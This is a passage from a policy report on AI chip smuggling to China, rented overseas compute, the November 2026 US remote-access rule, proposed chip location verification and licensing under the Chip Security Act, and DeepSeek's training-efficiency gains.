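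The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put it and six linked firms on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. US companies now need a license to deal with them, which the department will probably refuse, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. This judgment about risk doesn't establish that Megaspeed diverted anything. US authorities have been investigating the company since 2024, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* reports that Singapore is also examining possible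 breaches of its own laws. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The suspicion that Megaspeed sent chips to China rests on the gap between the number it imported and the number Nvidia found at its sites. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as equal to 111,000 H100s in computing power, but under its model it is possible that none of them went to China.

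Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* gives a much higher figure. It covers a report by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, and describes the whole $4.6 billion as having moved to China. But $4.6 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, including the chips that Nvidia found. C4ADS's own finding was about Megaspeed's ownership, which it called "unresolved".

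Enforcement came late in all three cases. Hao Global's exports ended in May 2025, five months before the guilty pleas. The Super Micro servers moved in 2024 and 2025, and the indictment followed in March 2026. According to Reuters, Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before the blacklisting. Late enforcement can still break up a smuggling business, but it can't undo any AI training a buyer did in the meantime.

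Politics adds to the delay. Before adding Megaspeed, the Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. The Business Times reports that the department held off on listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, because the administration wanted to avoid worsening the dispute with Beijing.

### From known cases to an estimate

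*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it indisputable that chips are reaching China illegally but says nobody knows exactly how many. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a user, often without entering the United States. Indictments and journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for the number of smuggled chips, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the report's authors. Any higher figure comes from a statistical model.

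Epoch AI's model estimates the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it starts with the total from all publicly alleged cases, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces this total because some allegations will be false or overstated and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up for cases nobody has found, assuming that about a quarter of all diversion has been discovered. That assumption could be badly wrong, so the model uses a range of 10% to 80%. The median result is about 530,000.

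Epoch AI estimates sales within China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters can find dealers because reselling controlled chips is legal inside China. The model assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI runs both calculations many times with randomly drawn inputs and combines the results, for a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time.

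The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000, or nearly nine-tenths. Prosecutors still have to prove the Super Micro case, and the Megaspeed investigation is still open. If Megaspeed's missing chips never left Southeast Asia, the documented total would shrink by about 40%. The chips covered by the guilty pleas in Operation Gatekeeper make up less than 1% of the total.

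Two older estimates broadly agree. CNAS (2025) estimated smuggling in 2024 alone by extrapolating from known cases. ChinaTalk's April count of China's compute includes a smuggling estimate that projects the CNAS figure through 2025. The table lists them alongside estimates of rented compute.

| Source | What it counts | Estimate | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | 10% of the training compute acquired that year (1% to 40%) |
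| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) | About a sixth |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | About a third |
| Institute for Progress | Rented, end of 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents | About a quarter |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Rented, November 2026 | 1.2 million H100-equivalents in clusters fit for frontier training | About a fifth |

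Epoch AI's smuggled share is twice ChinaTalk's partly because its total leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. By Epoch AI's figures, China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and adding 660,000 smuggled ones makes the smuggled share 35%. ChinaTalk divides a smaller number of smuggled chips by a total of 2.8 million that includes rented chips.

A widely repeated figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 is harder to trace. Tavenner attributes it only to "one estimate", which could be Epoch AI's count of 466,000 physical chips or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's count fits the wording better because the figure refers to chips. Epoch AI's range is 211,000 to about 1.1 million.

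The three models are less independent than they seem, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's model and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese dealers largely from CNAS. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of dollars to computing power in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, and some of the servers may not have held AI chips, so the gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

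C4ADS found far less when it counted individual transactions. Apart from Megaspeed, its documented cases total about $22 million: 56 chips worth $1.7 million that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026, $6.48 million of purchases in earlier government records, and $13.4 million of shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. At $25,000 a chip, this is under 900 chips. A document search finds only purchases that were recorded honestly enough to recognize, so this total is a very low minimum. The true number is probably in the hundreds of thousands, but we can't tell from the evidence whether it is closer to 200,000 or to a million.

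### Renting instead of buying

Rented chips probably matter more than smuggled ones for the most advanced Chinese models. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained theirs mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Chinese companies probably rent in the United States too, but Carnegie thinks they prefer other countries because the US government has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence at home.

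The Institute for Progress expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Nikkei Asia report. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the underlying numbers. The institute added up Chinese-made, legally imported, smuggled and rented chips, and put rented compute at 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 (22%) and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027 (32%). The institute was calling for tighter limits on cloud access when it made this forecast, so its 2027 figure is best read as what would happen without them.

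ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November after the new rule, gives a similar share. It uses a new model to estimate that remote access provides about a fifth of China's compute, whereas ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third. Such estimates are uncertain because nobody outside the data centers has seen the customer lists. But rented clusters still make up a third of the chips that Chinese labs can use to train their most advanced models, because they are much larger than clusters of Chinese-made chips.

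Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in a post on X that recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. No company can legally buy these chips for use in China, so the labs would have had to rent or smuggle them. DePue's evidence can't show which they did.

A data center can cut off a tenant the day a government orders it to, but US law can't reach a chip that is already in Shenzhen. Rented computing power is therefore easier to control than smuggled chips, and it is also the larger leak.

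### The rule of 19 November 2026

The replacement for the Biden administration's worldwide rule came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and took effect on 19 November. It mainly concerns remote access. (In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), AI chips are "super intelligence (SI)" chips, a new official name for the same products.)

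Under the main provision, anyone who exports AI chips or passes them on abroad needs a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has 15,832 TPP, so the limit is about 758 chips. The National Law Review (2026) calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would also exceed it. The limit applies to one data center or to several linked ones, including sites that share work over a network.

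A company selling chips to a data center must now collect the data center's checks on its tenants, including who ultimately owns them, and be ready to give these to BIS. If the data center refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers access through intermediaries and chips already in place, according to a second analysis in The National Law Review (2026). If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner needs permission, even if it bought the chips years earlier. Data centers that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

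A separate provision requires a license for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government considers diversion likely. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports monthly what it shipped and to whom. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, the rule also makes it harder for companies in several countries to have foreign factories make advanced chips they designed.

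The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company renting computing power in Virginia is unaffected, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to change this. It also exempts computing power used only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that picks videos for an app's users, if someone files the required notice. BIS will decide license applications case by case, and according to ChinaTalk it has not said which factors it will weigh.

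### Was renting already illegal?

BIS says the new rule partly restates an old one. In October 2023, the agency barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now reads those words as covering chips in a foreign data center whose main user is a Chinese company, even if that company never owns the chips. On this reading, many rental deals since 2023 broke the law.

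The National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, and that BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce limits that would have affected renting to China. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "significant but contestable". Other analysts had assumed the opposite of what BIS now says. Carnegie wrote in May 2026 that BIS had the authority to restrict foreign cloud services but had not used it, and Epoch AI described renting as generally permitted. According to Li, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to cloud services, presumably because lawmakers thought existing controls did not cover them.

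BIS's reading may yet prevail in court, and cloud companies could face penalties for deals they thought were lawful. But whatever the 2023 text meant, it did not prevent large-scale rental of computing power, since Chinese companies rented more than a million H100-equivalents while it was in force.

### What 750 chips can do

The limit looks strict beside what Chinese companies rent now, since 758 chips are about one sixteen-hundredth of 1.2 million. It is also less than half of what the Biden administration's abandoned worldwide rule would have let a customer buy in a year without a license. But a group of chips just under the limit can still do a substantial training run. Take 750 H100s, each doing 10^15 operations a second and spending 40% of that speed on useful work:

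750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, a Chinese company could repeat a run of that size on rented chips in about 127 days without anyone needing a license. The same calculation gives the following times for the chips in the smuggling cases, if their owners joined them into one well-connected cluster.

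| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Just under the rental limit | 750 | 127 days |
| Hao Global chips that probably reached China | 1,776 | 54 days |
| Super Micro servers allegedly diverted in April and May 2025 | about 29,000 | 3 days |

(The 29,000 assumes that the $510 million of servers held the same mix of chips as the full $2.5 billion.)

A cluster this small is impractical for training a model at today's frontier, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 750 H100s would take more than ten years. The limit restricts how fast a company can compute, not how much it computes in total, so it works by making large runs too slow to be worthwhile. It will be less effective as better training methods achieve the same results with fewer operations.

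### A state, a company and a small group

For China as a state, the leaks shorten the American lead without removing it. By the Institute for Progress's figures, an American advantage of roughly sixteen times in training compute corresponds to Chinese models lagging by about six and a half months, or about 1.6 months for each doubling. If China lost the third of its frontier-usable compute that it rents, it would fall back by a little over half a doubling, or about one month, and perhaps twice that if Chinese labs could no longer catch up through distillation. The six months in ChinaTalk's title is a lead in computing power, which is easier to gain than a lead in models.

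If states ever agree to limit their chips, smuggling would also make the agreement harder to verify, because each side would have to count what the other has. The ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, equal to 65 clusters of 20,000 H100s. Even a government that signed a limit in good faith might not know, within a factor of five, how many smuggled chips its own companies held.

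Remote access has been a main way for Chinese companies to train frontier models, and the new rule could block most of it. Companies are easier to control than smugglers because they have owners, contracts and products to sell. Ahmed relays early press reports of the rule's first effects. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks advanced chips, and data centers in the region reportedly now have spare capacity. The reports were written eight days after the rule took effect.

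Whether the effect lasts depends on enforcement, which is uncertain. ChinaTalk notes that a week after the rule came out, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive, although the investigation into Megaspeed was unresolved. The rule also relies on customers' paperwork, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case say that false records hid the real buyers. Chinese companies are looking for other chips. According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips in 2027.

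The limit applies only to customers headquartered in certain countries, whatever they train. A careless developer based in London or Dubai can rent 100,000 chips without being subject to it, and a misaligned system built there would be as dangerous as one built in Shanghai.

A small group hardly needs to evade the controls, because outside the embargoed countries it can rent chips openly, and even in China it can stay well under the limit. If it preferred to buy chips, it would face enforcement aimed at bigger sellers. Tavenner's interview describes the goal as disrupting large smuggling rings, since stopping every shipment is impossible. The smallest case on Epoch AI's list is a student who moved six chips. Buying 750 H100s to train a model would cost about $19 million at the prices in those cases, more than most terrorist groups can afford. But a group that can download a trained model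 needs only enough chips to run it.

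## Tracking chips after sale: the Chip Security Act

Export licenses and customer checks apply before a chip is delivered. After delivery, US officials rely on tips, intelligence and occasional inspections, and in the known smuggling cases they acted months or years late. The Chip Security Act, the third chip bill in the annual defense package, would require a check that continues after the sale, but this check would only help officials find a chip. Engineers have also proposed chips that count their own operations or stop working when a permit expires, which would matter more for preventing a catastrophe.

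### What the bill requires

The bill's backers in the House include Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who used to be a particle physicist. Under the text in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data center chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. The mechanism has to show reliably whether someone has diverted the chip to China or another country of concern. Any of these would qualify:

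- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce trusts, that every chip is accounted for and still under its control;
- ping-based location verification, in which the chip answers electronic signals;
- any other method that Commerce thinks can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip.

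Commerce would largely decide how strict the rules are. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and could choose whether to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would have made companies report any chip whose location they could not confirm. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule "may include" that requirement but does not have to.

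*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author admits to having no legal background, criticizes the bill's deadlines and inspections. Commerce now gets a year instead of the 180 days in the original bill, and better mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. The post also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced. This is a reasonable worry, since prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case set out replica servers before an audit.

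Foster's first plan was stronger than the June text. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in May 2025 that he wanted regulators to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (disabling a chip outside an approved area) or physical changes to hardware. In *The Chip Security Act*, supporters at the CAIS Action Fund say that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the clause, which only prevents anyone from reading the act as an order to install one. Another clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers.

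The House committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Like the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts, it was still awaiting passage with the defense bill in early December 2026. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed little in the final negotiations. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten additional staff.

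### What Nvidia said in public and in private

The sponsors argue that the technology already exists. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

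Nvidia's products give Foster's account some support. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips, and confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia was still playing down chip diversion in October 2026, calling the known diversion insignificant compared with the capacity China already has.

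On 30 November, three days before Nvidia's chief executive testified in the Senate, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence to verify their chips for Commerce Department audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Megaspeed alone had imported more than that. But Nvidia can't easily argue that tracking is infeasible while requiring customers to use such a tool. Its trade association could still reasonably object that nobody has tested tracking against smugglers trying to defeat it.

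### How a chip proves where it is

GPS is a poor way to find a chip, because satellite signals often can't get through data center walls and are easy to fake. Ping-based verification uses reply times instead. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that relies on trusted "landmark" servers at known locations. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key, and the check has four steps:

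1. The server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature. A recorded answer is useless because the number is always new.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip's key produced the answer.
4. The server uses the reply time to calculate the greatest distance the signal could have traveled.

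Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, and the server is in Singapore, roughly 320 km away. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, and half of that time was for the return journey, then the greatest possible distance is:

6 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 600 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip therefore can't be in Shenzhen. It might be elsewhere in Malaysia, or in Indonesia, but the check can show that it is not in China without finding the building.

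A slow reply proves much less. Congestion or a roundabout cable route could delay a legitimate chip's reply to 30 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 3,000 km, too far to rule out Shenzhen. Smugglers can also delay a reply, but they can't make a signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply still clears a chip. A slow reply only gives officials a reason to investigate, and the landmark servers have to be fairly close to the data centers to avoid too many false alarms.

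Much of the technology already exists. Advanced chips can prove their identity cryptographically, and developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips across its data centers in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

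Software could also reach some chips already in the field, but only if their owners install it and keep the chips connected, and a smuggler would do neither. The bill's main requirement applies when a company exports or moves a chip, so a chip that stays in the same Malaysian data center would not need a mechanism, although Commerce could still check its location. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler can most easily redirect them. A missing reply is useful evidence only if someone knows the chip should have been online by then.

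Tampering is a more serious problem. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* points out that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A smuggler could then put the key on an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer every challenge promptly while the chip trained models in Shenzhen. The paper proposes identifying each chip by its hardware "fingerprint" instead of a stored key. A prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

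### What tracking would be worth

CSET's September 2026 report evaluated physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation, including pings, on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET recommends using pings for routine checks and sending inspectors to follow up on the leads.

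This finding counts against the bill's provision that would let a company satisfy the requirement without pings. A replica server with no working chip could not sign a challenge, so pings would have exposed the trick that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. CSET still favors letting companies choose among methods at first, so that industry can test them, and having Commerce require the best ones later. It also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. It wants a certified third party to run the servers, because a chip seller, such as the maker of Fleet Intelligence, has a conflict of interest.

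CSET's report concludes that location verification is viable at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", which is more cautious than IAPS's estimate of under $1 million. Location verification would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but one of the report's authors told Tavenner in an interview that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. CSET also thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

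The most basic shortcoming is that knowing a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing. A chip verified to be in Singapore may be training a model for a Beijing company that rents it, or running software that nobody has tested for safety. Even if officials find a diverted chip, the act would give them no way to turn it off.

### Licenses, meters and slower links

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips, with each chip verifying its license before it could connect. No such system is in use, but Ansari (2026) describes a design for one in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a license for that number. The block checks the signature against a key permanently built into the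 chip at the factory, then grants itself an allowance of computation. Every operation uses up part of the allowance, and when none is left, the block cuts off the circuits it guards. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

The size of the allowance determines what the license can prevent. A cluster of 20,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks, so a monthly license would let the run finish before it needed renewal. Weekly licenses would give the authority at least one chance to refuse renewal during the run, but every legitimate data center would then depend on the authority to renew on time.

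Usage metering counts a chip's operations in a similar way but without the automatic stop, so an inspector could compare the count with what the owner has declared. H100s already count operations, power use and traffic between chips, but the chips' control software can access these counters, and their designers did not build them to withstand cheating. A stronger design puts a separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, where it monitors everything going in and out of the AI chip. That processor would be easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

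Limits on linking chips work differently, by restricting the communication between chips that large training runs need. Suppose that after each training step, a chip must exchange 200 gigabytes of results with chips elsewhere in the cluster. This takes 2 seconds at 100 gigabytes a second, but more than 3 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second. A chip could communicate at full speed with a small group of approved neighbors and slowly with all others, so a buyer could still run models on it but would struggle to train a very large one. Nvidia's A800 and H800, made for China, were a crude version of this, with slower links for every connection. The limit is less effective against training methods that need less communication.

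Ansari rates mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term (only engineering remains), requires R&D (plausible but without a working prototype) or speculative. The 20 mechanisms in the taxonomy include ordinary ones that are deployable now, such as cloud billing records. Software that recognizes AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic is also deployable if the cloud company cooperates. It was 95% accurate in tests, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their work. On-chip metering requires R&D. Ansari also places enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature mechanisms, which weakens the case for operating licenses and for link limits that a chip enforces selectively.

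According to an estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to spread. The total is five and a half to eight years, or roughly 2032 to 2034 if work began now. Any design that needs new circuits would also leave out the chips already in use. Production is growing so fast that these would soon be a minority, but there would still be enough of them for many large training runs.

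### What each mechanism could do about catastrophe

Assuming that the mechanisms work and that most chips carry them, their likely effects differ a good deal.

| Mechanism | Race between states | Misaligned AI system | Misuse by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Exposes some smuggling and would help count chips under an agreement | Shows where chips are, but not which ones a runaway model is using | Very little, since a small group can own or rent chips legally |
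| Operating license | Could halt a rival's training if the rival accepted such chips | Could stop a model once the licenses of its chips ran out | Works only if the authority knows whom to refuse |
| Usage metering | Lets each side check the other's declared training | Could reveal large amounts of computing that nobody approved | Very little, since running a downloaded model looks like ordinary use |
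| Link limits | Makes large training runs slower | Hinders training a new large model, but not running copies of an existing one | None once the model exists |

Only the license could stop a dangerous system that is already running, and only if its chips require one. The Chip Security Act would not by itself lead to such a requirement, because it exempts chips located in the United States. Even its location checks would not cover the domestic chips of the American developers most likely to produce a misaligned frontier system.

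A license system would also let whoever holds the signing key shut down hospitals' and banks' computers along with those running a rogue model. Anyone who stole the key could do the same or approve any training run. Sharing control between governments would not solve this problem. If a chip needed signatures from both the United States and China, either could disable data centers around the world by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, each government could license its own companies without limit.

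China has already objected to the idea. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over "serious security issues" with the H20 chip. The regulator said that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown features in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says publicly that its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The accusation doesn't establish that the H20 had a shutdown feature, but Foster had proposed a similar feature only months before, so Beijing had grounds to fear that later chips might have one.

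This matters most for a race between states, where controls work best if both sides use chips that carry them. A government that suspects foreign chips contain an off switch will prefer its own, even if they are slower. Huizenga's text addresses part of this problem by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they put American chips at too great a disadvantage against plentiful foreign ones.

Ansari argues that no chip can resist a determined state forever, so the hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that inspectors can see when someone has interfered with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes this approach to nuclear material. This could work between governments that have agreed to inspections, but it is of little use for a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, because no inspector will ever inspect it.

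## DeepSeek and the falling amount of compute a capability needs

Control of chips is much less useful if developers need far fewer of them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, convinced many people that this was happening. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model that did about as well as leading American models in DeepSeek's own tests. In January 2025 it released R1, which reasons through a problem before answering. Anyone could download either model, and V3 had apparently cost less than $6 million to train. Chatham House attributes the savings to better memory management and synthetic data (training text generated by a model), and cites DeepSeek as a reason to doubt that chips are a lasting chokepoint.

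### What V3 took to train

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster.

A standard formula gives the size of the main training stage. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses the same one:

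6 × parameters × tokens = FLOP

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training software works out how to correct it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the calculation is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

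According to the figures Rahman collects, this is about a sixth of the compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 (an estimated 2.1 × 10^25) and a twentieth of that for GPT-5 (an estimated 6.6 × 10^25).

V3 is weaker evidence against export controls than it first seems. China legally bought about 116,000 H800s before the rules tightened in October 2023, and DeepSeek trained V3 on fewer than 2% of that number. The model shows that the first rule was loose and that a skilled team could do a lot with a few chips, but not what a Chinese company could do without any good ones.

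DeepSeek got its $5.576 million cost figure by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and it stated that this left out earlier research and test runs. Buying 2,048 chips at $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 in the smuggling cases, would have cost about $51 million, and Rahman's allowances for servers and networking double that. But the lower figure is in one respect the relevant one for the spread of AI capabilities, because a competent group that reads the published report can skip much of the research DeepSeek had to pay for and rent chips for a single run.

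### Where the savings came from

The largest saving in compute came from a mixture-of-experts design, which splits parts of the model into many small networks, or experts, and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, the same run would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times as much. A router tends to favor a few experts and leave the rest idle. Developers usually correct this by adding a penalty to the training goal, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus in the router's scoring, and after every training step it lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

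DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers are less precise but faster to process, and they take up half the memory. According to DeepSeek, nobody had previously shown that this worked for such a large model.

The H800's main weakness was its slow links between chips, and a mixture-of-experts model relies heavily on them because its experts sit on different chips. DeepSeek scheduled the data transfers to run while the chips were computing something else, so the chips rarely had to wait. This removed much of the slowdown caused by the October 2022 rule.

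DeepSeek saved compute in a different way with R1. It built R1 from V3's base model through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. V3 had learned some of its reasoning from an early member of the R1 series during post-training, which took only 5,000 chip-hours, about 0.2% of V3's total.

### V4 and the links between chips

DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in April 2026. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula above, its training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times V3's total. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro was 3 to 6 months behind the best models in reasoning.

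The smaller V4-Flash was trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3. In DeepSeek's internal evaluations, its base version beat the base version of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most tests. So the compute needed for a given capability fell across DeepSeek's own models, even though its flagship grew.

DeepSeek put much of its effort into reducing the compute and memory needed to run V4. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic that V3.2 needed to generate each new token, and 10% of the memory to store its record of the text. V4 compresses this record, and in some layers it uses only the most relevant entries. The memory saving is particularly useful to DeepSeek because it expects to rely on Huawei chips, which are short of fast memory.

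V4 also matters for proposals to limit the speed of links between chips. DeepSeek calculates that for V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed can support 6.1 trillion operations a second. A chip doing 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second would therefore need about 330 gigabytes a second, and a faster link would not help. A modest cut in link speed would hardly affect such a model, but a severe one would, because a link of 1 gigabyte a second could support well under 1% of the chip's speed.

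### Efficient and still short of chips

DeepSeek still needs more hardware despite its efficiency. In April it said that "constraints in high-end compute capacity" were limiting V4-Pro, which it priced at up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro*. It expected the constraints to ease in the second half of the year, when Huawei was due to ship its Ascend 950 systems in large numbers.

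The shortage continued in November. On Sunday the 15th, users found that they could no longer resume long conversations after seven days of inactivity and that each prompt was capped at around 40,000 Chinese characters. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) counts eight service incidents since October. An industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* said DeepSeek may have to choose between training models, serving paying developers and offering free chat. These limits began before the US rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, so the rule is at most a small part of the explanation.

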